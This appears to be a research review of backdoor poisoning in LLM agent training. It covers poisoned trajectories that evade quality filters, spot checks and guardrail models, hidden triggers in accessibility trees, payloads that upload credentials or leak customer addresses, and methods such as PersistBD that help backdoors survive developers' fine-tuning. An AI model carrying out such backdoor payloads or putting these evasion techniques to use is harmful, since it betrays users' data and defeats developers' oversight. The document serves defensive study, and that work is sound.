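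Another coding experiment does not settle the question. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines whether a backdoor survives a developer's later training. To implant the backdoor, the researchers used 2,345 pairs of triggered and clean samples to train models of three sizes to upload a credentials file when a certain comment appeared in code. The ASR was 100% for all three. However, the 100 test cases came from the same dataset as the training samples, and the researchers checked only whether the model's next command was the malicious one. This corresponds to the test on familiar tasks, and they did not try fewer pairs.

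The 0.1% poison rate in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* represents about 500,000 documents and 100 million tokens, compared with 1,200 trajectories for the stated rate of 50%. The attacker in that paper has no control over later training, and its tests are single requests for a shell command. A fairer comparison would train the Qwen3.5 models on the poisoned shop data, or the shop's Qwen2.5 models on the poisoned coding data, and change nothing else. No study has done this.

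## Why poisoned trajectories pass dataset screening

A poisoned trajectory is easiest to stop before training, when a developer can still delete it. But developers filter their data mostly for quality. They remove failed tasks, broken tool calls, endless repetition and leaked passwords, and a poisoned trajectory may contain none of these.

### What developers filter out

*TOUCAN* (Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues, 2025) released 1,527,259 trajectories of agents using real online tools. The tools run on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. The researchers collected the specifications of about 2,800 servers from GitHub and a public registry, kept the 871 that anyone could reach remotely without a login, and then kept the 495 that worked when they tried out the tools. These steps don't establish that a server's operator is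 honest. Three open-weight models called the 495 live servers to produce the trajectories, so any server's operator could have tried to poison the data through a tool's output. *MCP-Flow* (2025) used web agents to find servers on MCP marketplaces and produced more than 60,000 samples from 1,166 of them.

Datasets for command-line and coding agents rely more on containers, which are isolated environments that a developer sets up for each task. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) generated 490,520 training samples with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes the data behind an open model, including two large pools of software-engineering trajectories, one where the agent could run its code and one where it could not. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to solve 5,704 code-restructuring tasks.

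| Dataset | Size before and after filtering | What the filters remove |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 1.53 million released, 119,300 used in their own fine-tuning | Failed connections, tool errors, local file paths; for fine-tuning, also low ratings for completeness or conciseness |
| Pi and colleagues | 490,520 used | Overlap with the test benchmark, replies that reveal the model's identity, Chinese characters |
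| *ZGCM-1*, code executed | 34,269 → 30,014 | Private file paths, strings that look like secrets, unfinished endings, excessive length |
| *ZGCM-1*, code not executed | 318,115 → 30,000 | The same, then everything below the highest quality scores |
| *Software Engineering LLMs* | 5,704 tasks → 4,572 trajectories | Failed tests, malformed conversations, repetition, garbled text, restricted terms |

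*ZGCM-1* calls its first filter a "structural and safety gate", using "safety" to mean privacy. Of the 36,878 trajectories the filter rejected from the larger pool, 35,259 contained private file paths and 1,361 contained apparent secrets. It could catch a poisoned trajectory that prints a password, but one containing a customer's name and address would probably pass. The dataset also includes at most 800 trajectories from any one code repository, so that no source dominates, but 100 poisoned trajectories were enough to compromise the shop agent.

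Developers are also starting to delegate filtering to AI agents. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) tested AI research agents that build training sets for other agents. The research agents independently chose much the same filters, keeping successful trajectories, limiting length, removing duplicate prompts and cutting repetitive loops.

### Too many steps to read

Few developers could read such a dataset in full. Song and colleagues' 13 datasets hold 1.3 million trajectories, which contain roughly 2.3 million rounds of interaction, based on the sizes and average lengths they report. At 30 seconds per round, one person would need about nine working years to read them. The software-engineering trajectories are especially slow to read because they average up to 26.8 rounds, depending on the dataset, and often include long files.

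Human checks therefore cover small samples. For *Video2GUI* (2026), which extracts trajectories from screen recordings, five experts rated 300 data points for accuracy, diversity and relevance. *GUI-360°* (2025), a dataset of agents using Microsoft Office, relies on GPT-4.1 to pick out successful trajectories. The model's labels matched human ones on 86 of the 100 examples compared.

Whether a random sample would contain any poison depends on the share of poisoned trajectories. If that share is $p$, a sample of $m$ trajectories includes at least one poisoned trajectory with probability

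$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

If 2.5% of the trajectories are poisoned, as in the shop experiment, a sample of 300 would almost certainly include at least one. If 100 are poisoned among 1.3 million, the chance is about 2%. So if an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned trajectories rather than a fixed share, spot checks are a reasonable defence for a small dataset but a poor one for a large dataset.

The reader would also have to recognise the poisoned step. Models wrote most of these trajectories, and they often make odd moves without any attacker. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) manually examined 20 failed attempts to fix software and classed up to 24% of the steps as mistakes. A reader could easily take an unnecessary call to another service for another such mistake. Most recorded tool calls also come with a written reason, and an attacker can have a model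 write a plausible one for the malicious call.

### Triggers that a reviewer does not see

The common format of Song and colleagues can store a web page's code, its accessibility tree and a screenshot. A reviewer will naturally look at the screenshot, while a text-based agent reads the tree. Boisvert and colleagues placed their browsing trigger in an invisible page element, so it appears in the text that trains the model but not in the screenshot.

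A program that scans text can't find a visual trigger, such as a 20-pixel patch of noise in a product photo, and a person who looks at hundreds of screenshots could easily miss it.

Human demonstrations have the same weakness. *OpenCUA* (2025) recorded screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and accessibility trees from people working on their own computers. The annotators could review and edit each demonstration before submitting it. An honest annotator could correct mistakes this way, but would find it hard to notice content that is in the accessibility tree and not in the video. A dishonest annotator could use the same step to insert poison.

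### Filters that keep successful trajectories

Many developers fine-tune only on a teacher's successful attempts. For coding tasks, an attempt succeeds if the final code passes a set of tests. The developers of SWE-smith, a widely used coding dataset, discarded about 61% of their recorded attempts for failing the tests, according to Slinko and colleagues.

A payload that runs alongside the task doesn't affect the tests, so its trajectory passes. The filter can even make the poison more concentrated. Suppose a share $p$ of the raw data is poisoned, all of the poisoned trajectories succeed, and a share $s$ of the clean ones do. After filtering, the poisoned share is

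$$p' = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,s}.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and SWE-smith's success rate of 39%, the poisoned share of the dataset rises to 2.5%. The number of poisoned trajectories stays the same, so this helps the attacker only to the extent that the attack's success depends on their share.

Success filters do stop payloads that make the task fail. When Syros and colleagues trained a coding agent to delete the user's files, the poisoned trajectories ended without a solution, so most tests would reject them. But developers increasingly skip this filter. Pi and colleagues found that a model trained on all 264,207 of their synthetic trajectories solved 12.4% of tasks on a command-line benchmark, while one trained only on the 83,448 successful trajectories solved 5.06%. Part of the gap is due to the larger amount of data, but they kept the failed trajectories. Their other 226,313 trajectories came from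 tasks without tests, so they could not have filtered those for success.

Other groups also train on trajectories without requiring them to succeed. *Terminal-World* (2026) labels its trajectories as successful or failed and keeps both. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* by Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), a 32-billion-parameter student trained on 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 16.1%, slightly more than one trained on 8,100 successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) stops the teacher after a few steps, before there is an outcome to check. On command-line tasks, the resulting model beat the best one trained on complete demonstrations, and the estimated cost of running the teacher fell by 83%. These results are good reasons to drop the success filter, but each of these methods would also admit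 trajectories with destructive payloads.

An alternative is to check every step. Slinko and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet label each step as good, unnecessary or harmful (hindering the task). The model labelled 4.1% of the steps in successful trajectories as harmful. On 444 steps that the researchers also labelled, it found only 28% of the ones they considered harmful. The model was not asked to look for attacks, so this figure is weak evidence of how well it would detect them.

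The training results also give developers a reason not to use such a check on successful trajectories, where it would matter most. The best student learned from every step of the successful trajectories, skipped harmful steps only in the failed ones, and solved 32.2% of tasks. When the researchers skipped harmful steps in the successful trajectories too, the figure fell to 29.4%.

### Four guardrail models

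A guardrail model classifies text as safe or unsafe. Boisvert and colleagues tested four of them on their own poisoned datasets for the browsing agent and the shop agent. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of poisoned samples the model detected, and the second is the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail model | Browser, poison added directly | Shop, poison added directly | Browser, poisoned environment | Shop, poisoned environment |
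|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.11% / 0.06% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% / 0.62% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.99% / 0.80% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 7.46% / 9.32% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

When the researchers added the poison directly, every model detected less than 8% of it. These detections are not useful even when the false-alarm rate is low, because clean samples far outnumber poisoned ones. With 454 poisoned steps among about 45,000 clean ones, AprielGuard would correctly flag about 14 and wrongly flag about 280, so only about one in 20 flagged steps would be poisoned.

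The guardrails failed because neither half of the attack looks dangerous alone. The triggers are harmless prose, and calls to outside services are normal in agent data. In Xu and colleagues' dataset, every tool call goes to a third-party server. The call in the shop example is harmful because the customer asked for an exchange and nobody asked the agent to send an address elsewhere. To detect this, a guardrail has to compare the call with the request and everything that happened in between.

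GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop conversations because they contain addresses and payment details, which a shop assistant has to handle. It also flagged such details in the poisoned conversations, but Boisvert and colleagues counted a detection only if the model flagged the turn with the attack. The two figures in each cell therefore measure slightly different things, and it is unclear how many poisoned conversations the model flagged for any reason.

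Data from a poisoned environment should be easier to screen than directly added poison, because it contains the planted instruction. In the browser data, AprielGuard caught most of it with no false alarms, but Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none. The researchers think the planted instruction manipulated these two guardrails just as it had manipulated the teacher. That is possible, but both had detected at most 1% of the directly added poison, so their detection rates could hardly have fallen further.

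### What remains after filtering

Boisvert and colleagues argue that even the best guardrail would miss enough poisoned trajectories for an attack to succeed. In the shop setting, GPT-OSS-Safeguard detected 20.8% of 200 poisoned trajectories, leaving about 158. In their direct poisoning experiments, 100 were enough for an attack success rate (ASR) of 97%.

For the browser, they write that 372 of the 1,242 poisoned steps would remain after AprielGuard's filtering. A detection rate of 69.3% actually leaves

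$$1{,}242 \times (1 - 0.693) \approx 381.$$

The published number is consistent with a rate rounded to 70%. The nine-step difference doesn't affect the argument, but the comparison that follows is weaker than it sounds. The researchers compare the remainder with 225 steps, the smallest number at which any attack succeeded. The attack became reliable at 454 steps, and they report no result for around 381 steps. These thresholds also come from direct poisoning with a different trigger, and nobody retrained an agent on the filtered data to see whether it still had a backdoor.

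The calculation also assumes that a developer deletes the steps the guardrail flags without investigating further. In the browser, AprielGuard would have flagged about 861 poisoned steps, with practically no false alarms, and missed the other 381, or about a third. A developer who read a few of the flagged steps would find the same planted instruction in each, could search for that text and would probably remove the missed steps too. An attacker would have to vary the wording to prevent this.

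GPT-OSS-Safeguard's alarms in the shop would be much less informative, since half of the clean conversations also trigger them. A developer who deleted every flagged conversation would lose half of the clean data. If ordinary customer data triggered alarms equally often in poisoned conversations, about 80 to 100 of the 200 poisoned conversations would remain. In the direct poisoning experiments, the attack success rate jumped from 1% to 97% within this range, so it is hard to predict whether the attack would still work.

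### Clean data can make an agent less safe too

Training on clean trajectories can make an agent respond worse to harmful requests, so a worse result after screening finds nothing is not reliable evidence of poison. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned five models on ordinary web or coding tasks. One of their datasets, CodeActInstruct, is also among the 13 that Song and colleagues combined. The table shows how the models responded to harmful requests before and after this training.

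| Model | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful code tasks completed | Harmful code tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% → 64.4% | 26.0% → 6.9% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | 20.6% → 54.8% | 4.1% → 4.1% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% → 60.3% | 2.7% → 11.0% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | – | – | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
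| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | – | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

The paper's introduction puts Llama's increase on harmful web tasks at 38.09%, but its table shows a rise of 31.5 percentage points.

Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, for at least two reasons. Some models refused less often. Before training, all of Llama's refusals of harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". After training on recordings in which every reply starts with an action, the model put most of its probability on starting with an action. The models also became more competent. GLM refused as many web tasks as before but completed more than twice as many harmful ones, probably because it had become better at using websites. Its success rate on ordinary web tasks rose from 5.5% to 17.0%.

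A drop in safety scores therefore indicates poisoned data only if it is much larger than the drop in a comparable model trained on data known to be clean. Good scores don't rule out poison, because the test requests probably don't contain the trigger. Restoring the refusals wouldn't help against the backdoors described here, because their victims make innocent requests that an agent has no reason to refuse.

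### Checks that look at more than one sample

Besides guardrails, Boisvert and colleagues tested a method that inspects the model's weights, and used GPT-5 models to judge a deployed agent's actions. They did not test any of the following ways to screen the data, some of which would probably have found the poison in these experiments.

The simplest check is to count outbound calls by destination. Every poisoned trajectory in an experiment sends data to the same attacker's address, so a count for the browsing data would have shown hundreds of calls to one unknown server. A developer could go further and reject every trajectory that contacts a host outside an allowlist of approved destinations. This works well for a developer with a fixed set of tools, but poorly for data collected from hundreds of public servers, because a malicious server in the collection would be on the list. An attacker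 could also send the data through an approved email or logging service.

Comparing similar samples might expose the trigger. In the browsing dataset, a search for nearly identical pages that lead to different actions would find each poisoned step and its clean original, and the difference between the two pages is the trigger. Ordinary deduplication, which often compares only the prompts, would not reveal this. But an attacker can avoid this kind of detection by leaving out the clean copies, which Syros and colleagues treat as optional.

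A developer could also replay trajectories. For coding data, this means rerunning the recorded commands in a container without internet access and logging every attempt to connect, which would expose the attempts even if the recorded command was disguised. Alternatively, the developer could give a trusted model the recorded history and see whether it ever chooses the suspicious action. *StateGuard* (2026) shows that the basic technique is practical. It replayed successful recordings of data-analysis agents up to a chosen step, introduced an error and let the agent continue, although the purpose was to create training examples, not to find poison. Replay is much harder with live services because their answers change. If the history includes an injection, the trusted model may follow it too.

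Provenance records, which show where each trajectory came from, can help developers trace poison once they find one example, but cannot detect it. *ZGCM-1* keeps a manifest that links each of its command-line trajectories to its task, collection method and test result. If one recording turned out to be malicious, the developers could find the others from the same source. For data from a poisoned environment, the record would also have to list every website and tool the teacher used, because the teacher itself is trustworthy. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends preferring trusted sources for pretraining text too, but warns that filters have little to detect when the poison is an ordinary sentence saying what to do when a certain file path appears.

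Stronger judges are the most general option, since they could read the whole trajectory and check whether each call serves the user's request. The only evidence so far comes from deployed agents, where Boisvert and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini caught every attack in the browser but none in the shop. Screening a dataset is easier in one respect because the judge can see how the task ended and there is time to compare trajectories. It can also be inexpensive. Slinko and colleagues paid $660 to have every step of 5,000 long coding trajectories labelled, or about 13 cents per trajectory.

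### Poisoned datasets outside the laboratory

Researchers made all the poisoned trajectories described above. Boisvert and colleagues worked entirely in controlled environments. Their results show that poisoned data could pass the usual filters. Neither their results nor the surveys of prompt injections on websites and GitHub show how often anyone has tried this.

Even if there were no reported cases, that would be weak evidence that public datasets are clean, because the usual filters would miss most of the attacks described here and a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. A systematic audit of the large public collections, starting with where their outbound calls go, would be more informative and would not require training a model.

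## Whether backdoors survive later training

Developers who download an open-weight model rarely deploy it unchanged. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on recordings of their own tasks, and often follow it with reinforcement learning. If the model came with a backdoor, this training might remove it before the developers learned of it.

Clean recordings don't contain the trigger, however, so they include no examples of the model behaving properly after reading it. The training loss therefore doesn't measure how likely the model is to produce the payload after the trigger. Clean training can weaken the backdoor only as a side effect, by changing weights that the backdoor also uses, and experimental results differ on how large this effect is.

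In *BadAgent*, the 2024 study of shell, browsing and shopping agents, Wang and colleagues used half of each dataset to implant a backdoor and a separate 30% as clean data for further fine-tuning. In tests on shell and shopping tasks, the attack success rate stayed at 90% or more for every model after this fine-tuning, and it made little difference whether the defender knew which layers the attacker had trained. But the fine-tuning was light, since 30% of the shopping data is only about 105 trajectories and the defender used QLoRA instead of training all the weights.

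### A poisoned base model in the shop and the browser

Boisvert and colleagues used far more clean data. They took their most heavily poisoned agents, with poisoning rates of 50% for the shop agents and 25% for the browsing agent, and fine-tuned them as an unsuspecting developer might. They trained the shop agents on 70 clean conversations from τ-bench's airline tasks plus 930, 1,930 or 4,930 general examples of tool use. They trained the browsing agent on the same recordings as before, without the poisoned samples. The researchers regard this as a strong defence because it trains the model on correct behaviour for the kinds of page where it learned the backdoor.

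The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90% on the airline tasks and at 100% in the browser. Task success improved at first, so the agents did learn from the training. A lighter version of the training, which used 500 or 1,000 clean samples and updated only weights added to the model, left the 7-billion-parameter shop agent's ASR at 100%.

The paper's account of the smaller shop agent is puzzling. It plots results for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and describes the attack success rate as remaining above 90%. But before any clean training, the 3-billion-parameter model with the same poison rate leaked data in only 54.6% of triggered airline trials. Training on airline conversations may have made the small model better at using tools, including the malicious one, but the paper doesn't discuss the difference.

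The clean training in the shop experiment was also light. Two passes through the 5,000 samples amount to about 310 updates of the weights. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a tenth of the rate used to implant the backdoor.

Boisvert and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on a different model, a 7-billion-parameter shop agent with a 5% poison rate that had not gone through clean fine-tuning. They trained it on 200 retail tasks without the trigger, rewarding it only for completing the task. After three passes, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%.

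The training tasks did not include the trigger, so there was no backdoor behaviour to penalise. The same was true of the coding backdoors in *Kerkoporta*, where the attacker ran the reinforcement learning before release. Even if the trigger had appeared, the agent could have sent off the customer's details, completed the exchange and still earned the full reward.

### Coding agents that lost most of the backdoor

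Fine-tuning had a very different result in Zhan and colleagues' 2026 study of coding agents that upload a credentials file. The developer first fine-tunes the model on 5,000 recordings of successful software repairs, then applies reinforcement learning on 1,600 repair tasks. All the recordings come from one public collection, but the attacker and the developer use different tasks from it.

Each trial gives the model an unfinished recording and scores only its next command. In the main test, the trigger appears at a random point in the recording. In a second test, the trigger appears as early as possible, so the model sees little history before it.

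| Model | ASR before clean training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | Early trigger, after SFT → after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% → 0% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% → 2% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% → 12% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the remainder largely intact. With 100 trials, the rise from 6% to 12% could easily be chance. In an earlier version of the experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model's attack success rate with an early trigger rose from 51% to 70%, which is better evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues say they cannot explain these increases and do not know whether they would recur.

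Reinforcement learning may have preserved the backdoor partly because it changed the model little. Its peak learning rate was a hundredth of that used in fine-tuning, and it ran for 150 steps, compared with 3,000 for fine-tuning. The reward depended on whether the agent repaired the software or came close to the reference solution, and the tasks contained no trigger. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this reward from that of the smaller weight changes.

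The 30-billion-parameter result is weak evidence about any model that people would deploy. The original model solved 33.7% of the tasks on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems. Implanting the backdoor reduced this to 6.7%, and the developer's clean fine-tuning lowered it to 4.7%. A developer who compared the downloaded model with the original would have rejected it. During the fine-tuning, the model's average loss fell from about 0.22 to below 0.03, which suggests it was memorising the recordings.

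More clean training lowered the attack success rate, but the choice of data seemed to matter. For the 7-billion-parameter model, another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 recordings lowered the rate only from 20% to 17%. From that point, 800 more updates on the same recordings lowered it to 16%, while 3,100 updates on 4,871 new recordings instead lowered it to 2%.

Training on new tasks may change more of the weights that the backdoor depends on. But the new recordings were all failed attempts, and this branch of the experiment ran almost four times as long, so the comparison doesn't prove that the new tasks caused the difference. The researchers also didn't check whether the model could still repair software afterwards.

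More of the backdoor survived in the earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped. The ASR after fine-tuning was 49% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 40% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The data that implanted the backdoor shared only two complete recordings with the developer's data, so these cannot explain much of the difference. Shared tasks might explain it, or it may come from variation between training runs.

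Even a low attack success rate can be useful to an attacker who has many opportunities. If each encounter with the trigger independently had a 2% chance of causing the upload, the chance of at least one upload in 100 encounters would be about 87%. A developer would struggle to detect what remains of the backdoor, because measuring its success rate requires the trigger.

### Initial strength and gradient compatibility

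To explain why some backdoors survive fine-tuning better than others, Zhan and colleagues look at what a single clean update does to the backdoor. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ be the loss on triggered examples, which is low when the model gives the payload a high probability, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$ be the loss on the developer's clean data. Their gradients, $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{cl}}$, point in the directions in which each loss rises fastest. Clean training with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights against the clean gradient:

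$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, G_{\text{cl}}.$$

For a small step, the backdoor loss afterwards is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}.$$

This depends on two things, the loss at the start and how the two gradients line up. The researchers therefore define the backdoor's strength $S$ and its gradient compatibility $C$ as

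$$S = -\log(\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} + \epsilon), \qquad C = \frac{G_{\text{bd}}^{\top} G_{\text{cl}}}{\lVert G_{\text{bd}}\rVert},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. If $C$ is positive, a step that improves the model on clean data also strengthens the backdoor. If $C$ is negative, the same step weakens it.

The researchers made many variants of one backdoored model and put each through the same clean fine-tuning. Among variants with compatibility near zero, the weakest kept an attack success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility generally kept more of the backdoor. The researchers could not vary strength and compatibility completely independently, so the results are better evidence that the two are associated with backdoor survival than that each has a separate causal effect.

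The three model sizes fit the same pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model, which had the strongest backdoor and the least negative compatibility, also had the highest attack success rate after fine-tuning. But three models are too few to test a theory with two factors.

The formula describes only the first update on clean data. A backdoor that works almost every time has a loss near zero, and its gradient is usually small too, so that update should barely change it. Most of the damage to the backdoor must come later, after the weights have moved and both gradients have changed. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation does not predict the whole course of training, and they do not apply it to reinforcement learning.

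The ASR is a limited measure of a backdoor's strength because it cannot rise above 100%, while the backdoor loss can keep falling. All three models in the table had an ASR of 100% before clean training. Two backdoors with that ASR on release may still survive clean training to very different degrees.

### A backdoor prepared for later training

An attacker who knows that a developer will fine-tune the model can prepare for it. PersistBD, a method from Zhan and colleagues, adds a training stage before release that increases strength and compatibility. The attacker does not have the developer's recordings, but uses similar ones to estimate the direction in which clean training will move the weights.

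| Model | Compatibility, ordinary → prepared | ASR after SFT, ordinary → prepared | ASR after reinforcement learning, ordinary → prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | −0.121 → +0.001 | 8% → 21% | 7% → 22% |
| 7 billion | −0.079 → +0.016 | 20% → 74% | 20% → 76% |
| 30 billion | −0.135 → +0.024 | 7% → 37% | 8% → 36% |

At 7 billion parameters, the prepared backdoor kept an ASR of 76% to the end. The finished agent solved 9% of the benchmark tasks, the same share as the agent with the ordinary backdoor, so the developer could not have told from its own results that one download was more dangerous than the other. With an early trigger, the ASR was 42% instead of 2%.

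On release, however, the prepared model was easier to reject. It solved only 1% of the tasks, against 4.3% for the model with the ordinary backdoor, and ran the payload on about 5% of inputs without the trigger. The developer's training then fixed both problems. When Zhan and colleagues left compatibility out of the preparation, the model ran the payload on 99% of inputs without the trigger, and clean fine-tuning removed the behaviour entirely. This is unsurprising, because ordinary recordings directly contradict a payload that runs without its trigger, but it means the result can't isolate the effect of compatibility.

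In these experiments, the attacker knows the developer's type of task and harness, and the attacker and developer draw their recordings from the same collection. Zhan and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives when the developer trains the model for a different job, which might change the weights in a way the attacker had not prepared for.

### Poison in the pretraining text

A backdoor planted during pretraining has to survive more stages of training than the backdoors above. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* pretrained command-line agents on text that was 0.1% poison, then put them through three clean stages: fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 shell tasks.

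The table shows how well the two triggers worked at each stage in the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs. One trigger is the company's name in a file path, which can appear naturally in a user's request. The other is the rare string of punctuation, which an attacker would have to plant.

| Trigger | After pretraining | After SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
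|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, Pass@32 | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, Pass@32 | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Clean fine-tuning raised the attack success rate (ASR) here. A freshly pretrained model has not yet learned to respond to a user's request with a command, so it can seldom carry out the attack even if it has learned the association. Fine-tuning teaches it this format, which makes the backdoor usable. The low initial ASR therefore doesn't measure how strong the backdoor was before clean training.

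The path trigger also worked on paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 92.0% on these new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents. Models trained on an unpoisoned corpus never produced the payload.

### What 32 attempts measure

Pass@32 counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the payload. If $p_i$ is the probability of the payload in one attempt at prompt $i$, the expected score over $n$ prompts is

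$$\text{Pass@32} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^{32}\right].$$

The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. The measure is a poor guide to what happens in a single encounter. For that, the same experiment also reported Pass@1, the share of all individual attempts that contain the payload. Pass@1 was 50.9% for the path trigger and 1.8% for the rare string.

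The rare string works much better on some prompts than on others. If each attempt had a 1.8% chance of success on every prompt, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on about 44% of prompts, but they did so on only 10.5%. The successes must therefore be concentrated in that small group, where about 17% of attempts succeeded. On most other prompts, repeated attempts would help the attacker very little.

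For the path trigger, Pass@1 rises with model size just as Pass@32 does.

| Parameters | Pass@32, average | Pass@32, range over three runs | Pass@1, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

The researchers suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through later training. The averages support this, but individual runs vary so much that the ranges for the two smaller models overlap. An additional run makes the trend look less regular. With the rare string, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 20.8% on Pass@32, while a 4-billion-parameter model with the same number of poisoned documents (50,000) scored 0.8%. But the smaller model trained on a smaller corpus, so its poison rate was higher (0.025% versus 0.01%), and each score comes from a single run.

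It is also unclear whether the trend continues in much larger models. In Zhan and colleagues' coding experiments, the backdoor survived best at 7 billion parameters, not at 30 billion, though the models also differed in ways other than size.

### Stated rules and sample conversations

The figures above come from poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose. Poisoning with sample conversations, which had the trigger in the user's message and the payload in the reply, barely worked. After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 92.7% with stated rules and 3.2% with conversations for the path trigger. For the rare string, it scored 10.5% with stated rules and 0% with conversations.

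The researchers propose that a model trained on a stated rule acquires something like a belief about which command a situation requires. Clean training teaches the model to use tools but never contradicts that belief, so the model can still apply it in a new format. Sample conversations instead teach the model a way of responding, which thousands of clean conversations can overwrite.

The data fit another explanation equally well. The sample conversations used 32 different chat formats, but not the finished agent's format. The model may have learned the attack only in those 32 formats. Its attack success rate was close to zero after pretraining and only 3.3% after fine-tuning, so the researchers never saw a working backdoor disappear. They could tell the two explanations apart by testing the pretrained model in one of the 32 formats and repeating the test after each clean stage.

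### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | How the attacker planted the backdoor | Clean training | Final ASR | What counts as a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, shop | Fine-tuning, half of the data poisoned | About 105 trajectories | About 94% | One task |
| Boisvert and colleagues, shop | Fine-tuning, a third of the data poisoned | Up to 5,000 samples, mostly unrelated to the shop | Above 90% | One whole task |
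| Boisvert and colleagues, browser | Fine-tuning, a fifth of the data poisoned | The original data without the poison | 100% | One whole task |
| Zhan and colleagues, coding | Fine-tuning, half of the data poisoned | 5,000 trajectories of similar tasks, then reinforcement learning | 7–20% | One next command |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, file path | Pretraining, 0.1% of the text poisoned | About 144,000 examples, then two further stages | 50.9%, or 92.7% on Pass@32 | One attempt, or 32 |

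The initial poison rate does not explain the pattern. Boisvert and colleagues' rates of 50% and 25% amount to a third and a fifth of the whole mixture. Zhan and colleagues poisoned a larger share, half of their samples, and their backdoor survived worst. The shop and coding experiments used similar numbers of poisoned trajectories, about 2,000 and 2,345, but the shop agent was trained on each one about five times and the coding agent fewer than two. The shop backdoor may therefore have been stronger at the start, but nobody measured this.

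A more likely explanation is how far clean training moved the weights. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates gives a rough upper limit on this movement. By that measure, clean fine-tuning could have moved the coding agents' weights several hundred times as far as the shop agent's largest clean run moved its weights, and perhaps ten to twenty times as far as the browser agent's did, if the browser agent trained on its whole dataset twice. This explanation is untested, since the agents, triggers and payloads also differed. A direct test would give the poisoned shop agent the same amount of clean training as the coding agents.

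The amount of clean training cannot be the whole explanation, because the file-path backdoor survived more of it, about 11,000 fine-tuning updates at a learning rate similar to the coding study's. That backdoor came from roughly 500,000 documents on a wide range of subjects, most of which the clean data was unlikely to contradict. The rare string appeared in just as many documents but left a far weaker backdoor, so the choice of trigger also mattered.

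The kind of clean data has a less certain effect. The shop agents trained mostly on unrelated tool calls, which may not have changed the weights that the backdoor uses. But the browsing backdoor survived clean data from the same sites on which the agent had learned it. The coding agents lost more of the backdoor when they trained on new tasks than when they repeated old ones. The effect may depend on whether the clean data changes the weights that the backdoor uses, and similarity of subject is only a rough guide to that. In VisualTrap, for example, much more of the backdoor survived when the researchers had poisoned the vision encoder than when they had poisoned the language model.

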